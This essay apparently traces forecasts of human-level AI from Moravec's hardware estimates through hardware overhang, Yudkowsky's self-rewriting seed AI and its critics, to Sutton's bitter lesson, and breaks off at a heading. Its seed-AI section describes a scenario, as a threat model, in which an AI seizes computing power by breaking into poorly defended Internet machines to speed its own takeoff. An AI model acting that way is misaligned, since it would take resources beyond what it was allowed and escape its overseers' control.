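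Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, is best read as predicting human-level AI for 2028, though readers disagree about the date. Some cite its heading "Human equivalence in 40 years", and Moravec wrote in 1998 that the book had scheduled humanlike performance for $10,000 personal computers in forty years. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which criticises all forecasts of this kind, instead reads the book as predicting human-level AI for about 2010, because Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations a second before then. But Moravec did not expect AI researchers to get the largest machines.

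Moravec's forecast for supercomputers came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at more than 10 trillion operations a second. Human-level AI did not follow. This is evidence against the view that hardware of this size would quickly produce it, but weaker evidence against Moravec's view, because he noted that robotics researchers couldn't use such machines.

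Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the estimate in its best-known form. It counts in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one basic step of a computer. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement at about a million places ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for one such detection:

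$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second} = 1{,}000 \text{ MIPS}$$

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. This estimate assumes very efficient programs that do the same work as groups of nerve cells. Simulating every cell would take more computing power. He also assumed one byte of memory for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections.

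Before 1998, Moravec had scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by number of nerve cells. Scaling by volume instead raised his estimate for the brain tenfold. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who works on brain simulation, objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that the retina is unusually regular and highly optimised tissue. He instead counted signals between small columns of cells in the brain's outer layer and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's number. Moravec replied that counting switching events is not a very useful way to measure computation, although he had done it himself in 1976.

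Moravec thought that computing power per dollar was doubling every year. At that rate, a hundredfold error shifts the forecast date by only about seven years.

Moravec also used chess to check his estimate. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is 1/30 of his estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brain's power to chess. But he had no independent reason for 1/30, and a reader might accept 1/3 or 1/1,000 just as easily, so the check barely constrains the estimate.

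In 2009 Moravec wrote that hardware costs had been falling more slowly since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. Grace (2015), who checked the forecast for the research group AI Impacts, knew of no evidence for the slowdown and found recent hardware prices in line with Moravec's earlier estimates.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Anyone who held that AI progress follows hardware had to explain why computers had improved so much between 1960 and 1990 while AI had improved so little. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) argues that as computing became cheaper, AI researchers bought cheaper computers instead of more powerful ones. They used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, when defence funding was generous, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations at the end of that decade. The power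 available to a single program therefore stayed near 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared to the brain of an insect.

Prices could not fall much further after 1990, so computing power began to rise instead, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In the same years, computers began to read text and recognise speech, and experimental vehicles drove themselves across country. Chess programs had never lacked computing power, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. These programs improved fairly steadily from 1956 to 1997.

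The timing supports Moravec, but in handwriting, at least, the data and learning techniques that LeCun and colleagues credited were improving as well.

Moravec noticed that greater computing power was changing how people wrote programs. At about 10 MIPS, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones of 1998 learned everything that way. He wrote that finely crafted, economical code gave the best results on a small computer, but larger programs had so many adjustable numbers that a learning procedure set them better than overburdened programmers could. This is a better argument for hardware than the one from 1976, which assumed that someone already knew the brute-force solution, because here the extra power helps to find it.

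He also expected systems to be trained on different computers from the ones that would run them. Big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, would work through large sets of examples, and the makers would copy the results into many cheaper machines.

Hanson questioned the theory in the same commentary. He asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the best computer any researcher has. If it depends on the typical one, a government could speed up AI by firing most researchers and spending the money on supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the best one, Moravec needed to show that nobody in AI had a much faster machine before 1990, but Hanson believed some had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors.

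Moravec had tried the Connection Machine in 1992, but its processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, when his desktop computer already provided 20. He also made a simple model with 1,000 researchers, each of whom costs $100,000 a year and has a 100-MIPS computer that costs another $100,000. If human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS and the price of computing halves every year, they reach it in year 20, since twenty doublings multiply power by about a million. If the government keeps only ten researchers and gives each a $10 million machine, they have enough computing power in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in time. Many advances depend on luck, he wrote, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

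That answer weakens the original claim. If discoveries need many people trying many things, progress depends on the number of attempts as well as the computing power used in each. Hanson pointed out that the model left out how many attempts are needed and what each costs. He added that if any number of researchers could work together without loss of efficiency, the best plan would be to stop all research until the day the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people. Moravec conceded that other obstacles would matter if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, but he held that under existing conditions computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

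Hanson also objected that Moravec had chosen chess, speech and handwriting, fields that many researchers had avoided because they seemed to need so much computing. Those researchers preferred problems that seemed to need knowledge, as Lenat did with Cyc, and faster hardware might not help much with those. In the same commentary, Wlodzislaw Duch, who works on neural networks, pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had emphasised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make and had achieved little. Moravec agreed that a mind needs an enormous amount of knowledge, but thought that most of it is unconscious and that McCarthy and others had tried to capture only the conscious surface of human thought. He hoped that robots would build up the rest in stages, as animals had.

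Moravec thought these stages would take decades. He compared computing power to water slowly flooding a landscape. The water had already covered arithmetic, was reaching chess and theorem-proving, and would cover hand-eye coordination and social interaction last. He expected industry to sell robots with the abilities of a lizard by 2010, then a mouse, a monkey and finally a human, at intervals of about ten years. Companies were selling small robot vacuum cleaners by 2005, as he had predicted, but nobody had a general-purpose household robot in 2010, even though computers by then were powerful enough, by his measure, to match a lizard's brain.

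### From Moore's law to a date

Other writers used the same reasoning to date human-level AI, relying on *Moore's law*, the observation that the number of components on a chip, and roughly the computing power a dollar buys, doubles about every two years. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, gave a version of the argument in 1985. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, based largely on the trend in hardware. Ray Kurzweil popularized the argument and predicted human-level AI for 2029. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) combined estimates of the brain's computing power, hardware trends and the prospect of copying the brain's methods to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first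 century.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out the argument these writers share. Processing power exceeding the human brain's will become cheap within a few decades, and people will probably write the software for human-level AI within about two decades after that. Human-level AI will therefore probably arrive before 2060.

The first step rested on a long trend and an estimate of the brain's computing power, both of which people could check. There was much less evidence for the second step. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, Sandberg (2010) notes that critics such as Chalmers usually attack the second step, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it. Shulman and Sandberg looked for evidence that better hardware improves AI and found a link that was "pretty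 weak, but not non-existent". Better hardware had helped a good deal in chess, text processing and computer vision. But hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence.

Moravec's history of the stall weakens this last piece of evidence. If AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS until 1990, then for half of those forty years most of them got little of the added computing power. A billionfold increase is also a hard standard, since nobody has a scale on which intelligence could rise that much.

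Sandberg suggested that AI depends on rare insights that people must reach one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten years, because each experiment must finish before anyone can build on its result. In that case AI could arrive long after the hardware was ready.

### Hardware overhang

If software is late, computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime, and a hardware overhang builds up. Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon argued this in 2012, calling it a "computing overhang", and *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) uses the same term. Once the program exists, its owners could copy it onto the available machines. According to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), the first powerful system would then probably be one of many from the start, and AIs could soon outnumber people.

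The size of the overhang depends on the length of the delay, $D$, and on the time the price of computing takes to halve, $T$. If a budget would have bought exactly enough computing for one human-level mind when the hardware was first ready, then after the delay the same budget buys enough for

$$N = 2^{D/T} = 2^{20/2} = 1{,}024$$

minds, with a twenty-year delay and prices that halve every two years. The owners could run about a thousand copies side by side. If the program can make use of faster hardware, they could instead run one copy a thousand times faster, which would do a year's thinking in about nine hours.

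Without the delay, the same project starts with one mind. On a constant budget, it has two after two years and takes twenty years to reach 1,024, the number that the project delayed by twenty years starts with. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. A ten-year delay gives 32 minds instead of 1,024, and so does a twenty-year delay if prices halve only every four years.

Sandberg therefore expected an early takeoff to be gradual and a late one to be sharp. If software is easy, the first human-level AI would use nearly all the computing its builders can afford, and its later growth would depend on new hardware. If software is hard, the change would come suddenly after a long period of disappointing progress, when few governments would be prepared and whoever got there first would be tempted to neglect safety. Sandberg considered slowing Moore's law but doubted that anyone would want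 to. He was more hopeful about brain emulation (scanning a brain and simulating it in detail), because people could speed up that research and hardware would probably be the limiting factor.

Moravec expected AI to arrive soon, but he described decades of gradual improvement. Someone who expects a longer wait because they agree with McCarthy that AI needs new ideas may have more reason to fear a sudden takeoff. Many people would instead expect the earlier forecast to go with the more sudden takeoff.

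But the thousand spare minds exist only if nobody finds an earlier use for the hardware. A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, objected that people would already have put these resources to use while AI was below human level. More compute can partly make up for a poor algorithm, so the first program to reach human level might well be an inefficient one that fills the largest computer available. It would then arrive sooner than an efficient program and leave little overhang. Another participant replied that the ability to use resources might come in a jump. AI below a certain level might be unable to read at all, or the right algorithm might have little in common with methods that rely on large amounts of hardware. The size of the overhang therefore depends on whether weaker programs benefit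 from more compute, as chess programs did and Cyc hardly did.

Sandberg's argument is also in tension with itself. He explains the delay by saying that extra researchers contribute little, because insights come one after another, but the sharp takeoff depends on a thousand new artificial researchers contributing a great deal. If ten thousand people can't do in one year what a thousand do in ten, a thousand copies of a human-level AI will run into the same limit. One very fast AI would do better, since it could think through successive steps sooner, but it would still have to wait for its experiments. Copies could still do a huge amount of ordinary work, so society might change suddenly even if AI research didn't.

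Sandberg also thought it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. His point holds only if the hardware is ready early. He and Bostrom had estimated in 2008 that emulating a brain's signalling nerve cells would take about $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, some 10,000 times Moravec's figure. If AI needed that much computing power, and prices halved every two years, the hardware would arrive about 27 years later than Moravec expected. AI could then arrive late because the hardware did, with no overhang.

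A different kind of overhang could appear even if hardware sets the pace. Sandberg compares the compute available with the compute needed to run one AI, but training one takes far more. A computer that spends an hour training Nielsen's small network could use it to read millions of digits in the next hour. If the first human-level AI comes out of a very large training run, its builders may already own enough computers to run many copies when training ends. Moravec's factory computers, which train one program for many robots, would also have this spare capacity.

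## The self-rewriting program: a fast takeoff on modest hardware

At seventeen, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if computing power doubled every eighteen months and computers were doing the research. If the researchers run on the chips they design, they think twice as fast after each doubling. The next doubling then takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into three years. This argument adds Good's feedback loop to Moore's law. By 2008, when he debated takeoff with Hanson in a series of blog posts that included *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky thought his old question sounded "horrifyingly naive". He now expected the feedback loop to come from an AI rewriting its own code on existing computers, rather than from improvements in chips.

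### The plan of 1999

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building a seed AI, a program that would redesign itself and then use the intelligence it had gained to do so again. Yudkowsky wanted it built by 2010, or preferably by 2005. These dates were deadlines rather than forecasts. He feared that nanotechnology, which would build machines molecule by molecule, might soon allow wars that killed everyone, and he wanted a superhuman AI to exist first. The wiki of the discussion site LessWrong contrasts seed AI with Cyc and with IBM's question-answering system Watson, which improve only when people change their code.

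Yudkowsky expected a real mind to take a great deal of original design. He denied that AI was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", or of a few simple principles and a lot of knowledge, which was roughly Lenat's plan for Cyc. He thought the founders of AI had believed in simple theories because nothing else promised success on such small computers. Because he thought no single project could pay for all the design work, he wanted volunteers to write the core, which he called Aicore, as open-source software that anyone could read and improve. Companies would use early versions to find mistakes in ordinary programs, and their profits would pay for better versions.

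After the Singularity Institute started work in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note calling much of the plan obsolete. He wrote that a better understanding of seed AI might let a private team build one with fewer resources. He was judging a design on paper. In *Milestones for GISAI*, an email of August 2001, the first milestones were still to get the parts of the program working separately and then to have them produce one complete thought together.

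In *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, an email from June 1999, he put "massive hardware" first on his list of needs and hoped to reach it over the Internet. He worried that Intel might stop making faster chips because ordinary software no longer used all their speed. His remedy was what he called scalable software, which does its task better, not just faster, when it has more computing power. Deep Blue was one of his two examples. He wanted word processors and accounting programs to work this way too, so that customers would keep paying for the hardware his AI would later need.

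He thought writing such software required a new programming language, which he named Flare. The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) explains how it would help a program change itself. Flare would store code as a tree of labelled parts, and programmers could attach notes to any of them. They might give a function one note forbidding it from altering anything outside itself and another containing a speed test. The AI could then edit the function, run it, discard the edit if it broke the rule, and otherwise keep whichever version was faster. This makes experiments safer but gives little help in choosing which ones to try. The Institute estimated that at least nine-tenths of the work on self-improving AI was cognitive science and had very little to do with programming languages.

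### Eurisko, the best existing model

Yudkowsky's other example of scalable software was Eurisko, which Lenat wrote before he turned to Cyc. *The Plan to Singularity* calls it the best existing example of a seed AI. Some of Eurisko's heuristics helped design fleets of spaceships for the war game Traveller, and others suggested new heuristics or changed old ones, including themselves. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". According to Lenat, most of the conceptual work went into finding a notation in which rules could usefully change themselves without constantly breaking.

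Eurisko became Traveller champion without having played against a human, and it helped design computer chips. Yudkowsky admitted in 2002 that its results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated. Lenat had not released the code, so others could not easily check the results or build on them.

Eurisko's rules had improved themselves a little, and the improved rules made a few more improvements, but each round produced less than the one before until progress stalled. Lenat helped by removing bad rules but still couldn't restart it. Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko lacked insight, because it changed its rules either blindly or by simple procedures, while people can use what they know about a problem to skip most of the search. Hanson pointed out that Lenat had his own theory, which was his reason for starting Cyc, and found it quite plausible. Cyc's later history doesn't support Lenat's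 theory much, but nobody has tested Yudkowsky's either.

Yudkowsky used a simpler program to show how self-improvement can stall. An optimising compiler rewrites other programs so that they run faster without changing what they do. Suppose that it has more possible speedups to search through than it has time for, and that someone runs it on its own code. It becomes 20% faster, so on the next run it gets through 20% more of the search and finds a further 4%. The run after that adds 0.8%. The total gain approaches

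$$0.2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^3 + \dots = \frac{0.2}{1-0.2} = 0.25$$

and never passes 25%, however often the compiler rewrites itself.

A program that can change its own code doesn't necessarily take off. Eurisko could even change the rules it used to change its rules, but it stopped well short of general intelligence. Yudkowsky concluded that a program must already be fairly intelligent before rewriting itself does much good. This is reasonable, but his only example of a working seed AI, Eurisko, had failed to take off.

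### How a seed AI would pull ahead

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gives the fullest account of what would happen after that point, though most of the paper is about reaching it. He argues that intelligence needs many specialised parts that depend on one another, and that a mind missing an essential part doesn't work at all, just as a person can't live without a heart. He accuses AI researchers of "physics envy", meaning that they look for one principle to explain everything, as physicists do. He extends this criticism to neural networks. They could learn almost any problem that was easy enough for the available computing power, but he thought this was a long way from general intelligence.

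People would therefore have to design the parts. His 2001 milestones include writing the concept of "three billiard balls" into the program by hand, then "four", then "number". The programmers would later delete "three" and see whether the program could form the concept again. He guessed that a system partway through these milestones could learn tic-tac-toe.

A program with some general intelligence would have several advantages over people, starting with access to its own code. Human programmers have no natural sense for code, and Yudkowsky compared them to painters without a visual cortex who have to work out each dot by reasoning. Designers could give an AI a sense for code as direct as human sight. It might then program better than people while still being worse at most other things.

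Its second advantage would be serial speed, or how fast it can take steps that depend on one another. A nerve cell can send at most about 200 signals a second, while chips in 2002 could carry out billions of steps a second. A chain of a million steps would take nerve cells at least 83 minutes, but a chip running at two billion steps a second would finish it in half a millisecond. Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI might have to use much of this speed to imitate what a brain does in parallel. He expected the largest gains in simple, routine thinking.

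The AI could also change its own design in ways that evolution can't change an organism's. Natural selection keeps a change only if it is useful immediately. Suppose an eye needs five new parts, each produced by a gene that a fifth of the population has. Only one individual in 3,125 would have all five, so evolution has to add the parts one at a time, and each must be useful without the later ones. An AI that understood its own design could plan several changes that depend on each other and make them all at once.

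Finally, an AI could absorb new hardware. In the five million years since *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, the front part of the brain grew to six times the size expected for a primate. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a sixfold increase takes

$$18 \times \log_2 6 \approx 47 \text{ months},$$

or 3.9 years. A project with impressive results might not even have to wait that long, because new funding could buy it hundreds of times as much computing power at once.

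These advantages would reinforce one another. Yudkowsky called human accumulation of knowledge weak self-improvement, because the brains that produce the knowledge stay the same. Improving a seed AI would also make it a better programmer, and so better at improving itself. For him, the important question was whether each improvement would reveal enough new ones for the process to continue. He admitted that he had no idea how intelligent a program would have to be before this could continue without human help, or how fast it would then go. He also warned against treating the process as a shortcut, because people would first have to build a good deal of general intelligence into the program.

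It concedes, too, that people had an enormous advantage in raw computing power. Yudkowsky counted each signal passing through a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, as one FLOP. He put the number of synapses at 100 trillion, so if every one of them carried 200 signals a second, the total would be

$$10^{14} \times 200 = 2 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP/s}.$$

The real figure is lower, because most nerve cells signal far less often than they can. But Yudkowsky wrote that the brain still had far more processing power than any supercomputer or cluster of the time, and perhaps millions or hundreds of millions of times as much as a personal computer. He added that nerve cells are naturally suited to work such as recognising patterns, which might take computers enormous processing power to imitate.

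### Leitl's objection

Eugene Leitl, who often argued with Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in future technology, thought this difference in computing power was the central problem. Yudkowsky announced Flare there in July 2001, in *PROJ: Flare*. Leitl replied the next day, in *Re: PROJ: Flare*, that a seed would be a number-crunching project with "a rather impressive hardware hunger", even by the standards of machines a decade away. He thought playing chess and proving theorems needed little computing power, but thinking well enough to rewrite oneself needed a lot. He expected the seed to evolve through competition among many programs in a fast simulated world, running on thousands of processors and eventually on custom chips. A day later, in *RE: PROJ: Flare*, he called programming languages irrelevant.

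The two had already disagreed about this in 1999. Leitl suggested letting 100,000 processors make random changes to programs and keep the ones that survived, while also evolving better ways of making the changes. In *Re: COMP: AI substrate*, Yudkowsky answered that the result would be only a very big "pattern-catcher".

*Re: PROJ: Flare*, Yudkowsky's answer to Samantha Atkins in the Flare thread, was about the merits of the older language Lisp. The hardware question came up again in August, in a discussion of one of his essays. According to *Re: The Dazzle Effect*, any profitable business could already afford enough hardware to start developing AI if it knew what it was doing, and this had probably been true since 1995. A business that did not know would probably need much more hardware than a human mind contains. The message borrows Leitl's image of a Moon made of "computronium", matter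 arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and says that waking it up would probably not take much work.

Both sides accepted that a very large amount of computing could replace understanding. Yudkowsky expected people to understand intelligence well enough to design it, which would make most of Leitl's computing unnecessary. Leitl thought people would need that computing to find the design. In *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, from 2000, he had named two bottlenecks, fast enough hardware and a way to make it act intelligently, and proposed using existing machines to search for the second.

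The August message does not really answer Leitl, because a business with enough hardware to start may still not have enough to finish. The message's estimate for 1995 also depends on an understanding that nobody had. The systems that later came closest to general ability needed computation on a scale nearer to Leitl's, although they came from training rather than simulated evolution.

Leitl also doubted that existing computers could run the finished program. In *Re: Hawking on AI dominance* (September 2001), he said they were too slow, and that clusters of more than a few thousand machines had problems with power, cooling and breakdowns. The following year, in *Re: The Human Brain*, he noted that estimates of the computing needed for human-level intelligence had kept rising as people learned more about the brain.

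Yudkowsky thought a seed AI could get the hardware for a fast takeoff from the Internet. When someone asked in May 2001 whether a seed AI built that year would lack the computers, he replied in *Re: making microsingularities* that the Internet already had enough computing power, much of it "poorly defended". Once an AI matched a person, he expected better software and added hardware to carry it to superintelligence in weeks. He gave few figures. When a participant in the discussion that August cited his 32 processors running at 2 GHz as the minimum for a seed AI, he answered that he had made the number up as an example.

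### A human-level mind on a desktop computer

Yudkowsky's boldest statement about hardware comes from the 2008 debate, in a comment under a post by Hanson about manufacturing, where he briefly objected to estimates of "human-equivalent computing power". He wrote that Moravec's 1988 forecast of computer speeds had been more or less right, but that Moravec had probably overestimated how much computing power a mind needs. Yudkowsky suspected that someone could build a mind roughly as formidable as a human one on a desktop computer of 2008, or "maybe even a desktop computer from 1996", and that a superintelligence could probably do it on something substantially smaller. He called this "a very rough eyeball estimate", with no real numbers behind it, and said that AI theory was in too poor a state to provide any actual evidence against Moravec's figure.

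According to Moravec's history of hardware, a typical AI researcher's computer in 1996 ran at less than 500 million instructions a second, at least 20,000 times slower than the 10 trillion operations a second he allowed for a brain in 1988. Yudkowsky's 2002 estimate implies a much wider gap, with the brain having at least a million times the raw computing power of a personal computer from that year. Such a computer could still match a brain's intelligence if the brain wastes at least 99.9999% of its computation.

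Yudkowsky expected so much waste because nerve cells are slow. If a cell can signal only about 100 times a second, anything a person does within a second has to take fewer than 100 steps in a row. He suspected that the brain makes up for this by doing vast numbers of things at once, and that most of this work amounts to looking up stored answers. A fast computer could work out an answer when needed, or work it out once and reuse it. Turing's "margin of safety" rested on the same difference in speed. This difference is a good reason to think that a computer could manage with fewer operations than a brain, but it doesn't justify a factor of a million. Yudkowsky's guess also covers only running a finished mind, while Leitl's objection was mostly about the computing power needed to find one. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, restated the case for small hardware in 2025.

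A small computer was only the starting point. In the debate, Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a cluster of a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it had already identified. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power by breaking into badly protected computers across the Internet or by renting it legally. He thought this might make the AI only ten times as fast, which would cut the fifty years to five. For a takeoff of weeks or hours, the AI would also have to use its first gains to find others quickly. Yudkowsky expected that it would, because every later improvement to the program would run on 10,000 times as much hardware. This is the hardware overhang that Sandberg described, except that the AI takes over other people's machines instead of using its owners'.

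More hardware would not help a bad program. Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon.

### The argument from chimpanzees

His main evidence that algorithms matter more than hardware was the difference between people and chimpanzees. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but only humans have been to the Moon. If the extra size explained the difference, he argued, evolution would have produced humans much sooner, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection. He concluded that most of the improvement must have been in the brain's algorithms.

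Yudkowsky also inferred that an AI could gain a great deal from computers that already existed. In a chess program that searches every line of play, each small gain in skill multiplies the computing required. If intelligence in general worked like that, a human might need a brain a hundred times the size of a chimpanzee's, but a brain four times the size was enough.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky adds an argument based on the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If more thinking were of little use, natural selection would favor keeping the saving, and the brain would shrink. Over most of human evolution brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this kind of effect the Jevons paradox. For example, people may spend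 more on lighting in total once each lamp becomes cheaper to run. The argument also gives hardware an important role, because better algorithms made larger brains worth having, and the same might be true of larger computers.

Differences among people are weak evidence either way. Brain size correlates with measured IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or disease may explain part of that. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Many colleagues of the mathematician John von Neumann thought he was the cleverest person they had met, yet he did not seem to need a brain even twice the normal size.

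Language may explain much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee must discover most things for itself, while a person inherits the discoveries of billions of others. If the decisive change was the ability to pass knowledge on, it could happen only once, and an AI with a better brain than ours would not pull ahead of us as we did of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky took this argument seriously and worked through several rounds of objections and replies. He accepted that humans had crossed a threshold, but thought they might be only slightly past it. People cannot copy skills directly to each other, as AIs might, and he was extremely sceptical that every such threshold lay in the past. Neither side can settle the question, because there is only one case to study.

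Even if Yudkowsky is right about all this, the comparison shows only how much more hardware human intelligence took than chimpanzee intelligence, not how much either requires. Using his count of one FLOP per signal, a chimpanzee's brain would have about a quarter of the human total, or up to $5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s, which was also far beyond any desktop computer of 1996 or 2008. The argument makes it less likely that superhuman intelligence needs vastly more computing than human intelligence, but it doesn't support the idea that human intelligence needs only a little.

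### A model of the returns

Yudkowsky also tried to say in mathematical terms why takeoff should be sudden. Someone who owns bonds and spends the interest earns the same amount every year, so total earnings $y$ after time $t$ grow in a straight line, $y = mt$. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, growth depends on what has already built up:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = my, \qquad y = e^{mt}$$

when $y$ starts at 1. Evolution improved brains from outside, he argued, as someone might pay a fixed sum into an account. A self-improving AI would reinvest. He expected this to lead either to a standstill, as with Eurisko, or to an explosion. A gradual takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a very narrow keyhole.

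The equations alone don't make the keyhole narrow. If growth depends on the square root of what has built up, so that $dy/dt = \sqrt{y}$, then starting from 1 the solution is

$$y = \left(1 + \frac{t}{2}\right)^2.$$

This gives 36 after ten units of time and 121 after twenty, which is steady growth rather than a standstill or an explosion. Many other laws of diminishing returns behave similarly. Yudkowsky knew that weak returns would give slower growth, and he did not believe that anyone could predict an AI's path by solving such equations. He based his case on the history of evolution, which had improved brains at a steady or rising pace while working at a roughly constant rate. He saw no reason for the difficulty to increase sharply just above human level. He mentioned that intelligent designers might meet diminishing returns where evolution did not, but dismissed this as a small loophole.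 He gave it too little weight, since intelligent designers may find the easy improvements first.

The 2013 paper is more careful and treats the size of the returns as an open problem. It gives an example in which self-improvement is almost worthless. An AI that puts in $w$ units of work gains only the logarithm of $w$, so 1,000 units yield a gain of 6.908. Adding this gain to the original work and trying again raises the gain only to 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing.

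Speed matters as much as the size of the return. Yudkowsky compares an investment that multiplies itself by 100 in a year with one that grows by a factor of 1.001 every hour. The second looks tiny, but a year has 8,760 hours, and

$$1.001^{8760} \approx 6{,}300.$$

An AI would therefore prefer small changes to its code over new chip factories, as long as it could keep finding such changes. The chain reaction in Fermi's reactor grew slowly because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that arrived late. If the immediate neutrons alone had kept the reaction going at the same multiplication factor, it would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Waiting for new chip factories would slow an AI's growth in a similar way, but Yudkowsky expected an AI not to need them until its abilities were already far beyond people's.

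Thinking faster doesn't help much when researchers are waiting for equipment. Yudkowsky pointed out that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time, while mathematicians need hardly any equipment. Most laboratories close at night, which suggested to him that their researchers' thinking was the main limit. He did not work out how much faster thinking would speed up AI research, which depends on how much time on large computers the experiments need.

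By 2013 Yudkowsky had dropped Moore's law from his account of takeoff, and he called it pointless to predict the arrival of AI from hardware trends. He was less sure about hardware than his remark about desktops suggests. He said he knew relatively little about the returns on size, and he could not rule out that some large organisation would develop AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start. He thought better algorithms might then bring even larger gains. He also described a group that gets exciting early results from a self-improving program and incautiously runs it on 100,000 times as much computing power. The program might then take off without anyone having had a new idea, much as a reactor can go critical when its builders add one more layer of uranium.

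## Scale and general learning: how large training runs became central

In 2002 Yudkowsky still expected people to design the parts of a mind one by one. Over the next fifteen years or so, neural networks trained on large amounts of data displaced hand-designed methods in most of AI. Many researchers came to think that people should build as little human understanding of a subject as possible into a program, and let a general learning method use as much compute as is available.

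### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton wrote that, over seventy years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had proved the most effective, "and by a large margin".

His explanation rests on the difference between short and long periods. During a single project the available computers hardly change, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add what the programmers know about the problem. If the price of computing halves every two years, a dollar buys less than three times as much computing at the end of a three-year project as at the start, but about a thousand times as much after twenty years. Methods that can use the extra computing overtake those that can't, and built-in knowledge tends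 to complicate a program in ways that make the extra computing harder to use.

Sutton's first case is chess. Most researchers in computer chess had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 using massive search on special hardware. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people play. But Deep Blue also relied on human chess knowledge, so it is not a very pure example of Sutton's point. *Deep Blue* (2002), by the machine's builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, describes an evaluation function that recognised about 8,000 patterns on the board. The builders also had help from grandmasters.

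Go took about twenty years longer. A player has around 250 possible moves each turn, so a computer 1,000 times faster can search only about 1.25 moves further ahead. The founders were right that faster search alone would not get far in Go. As Sutton says, combining search with learning made the difference. The program plays against itself and learns a value function, which estimates each side's chance of winning from a given position, so it no longer has to follow every line of play to the end. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned from records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and random play, and after three days of training it beat that version 100 games to none.

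DeepMind then applied the same approach to chess. Its program AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero needed far less search during a game because its knowledge of chess was stored in numerical weights, which it had learned beforehand using a great deal of compute.

In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Many entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states and estimate from recordings how likely each state is to produce each sound. These statistical methods did much more computation and won. They were later replaced by deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and relies on even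 less human knowledge. Computer vision developed similarly. Researchers first looked for edges, simple solid shapes, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image. Trained networks then did much better with hardly any of these hand-designed methods.

Sutton chose these four cases himself, and two of them, chess and speech, are among the fields Hanson had accused Moravec of picking because they obviously needed a lot of computing. The cases show that a pattern has recurred, but they don't show that it has to. Everyday knowledge, which Lenat tried to write down for Cyc, was always the harder test.

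### AlexNet

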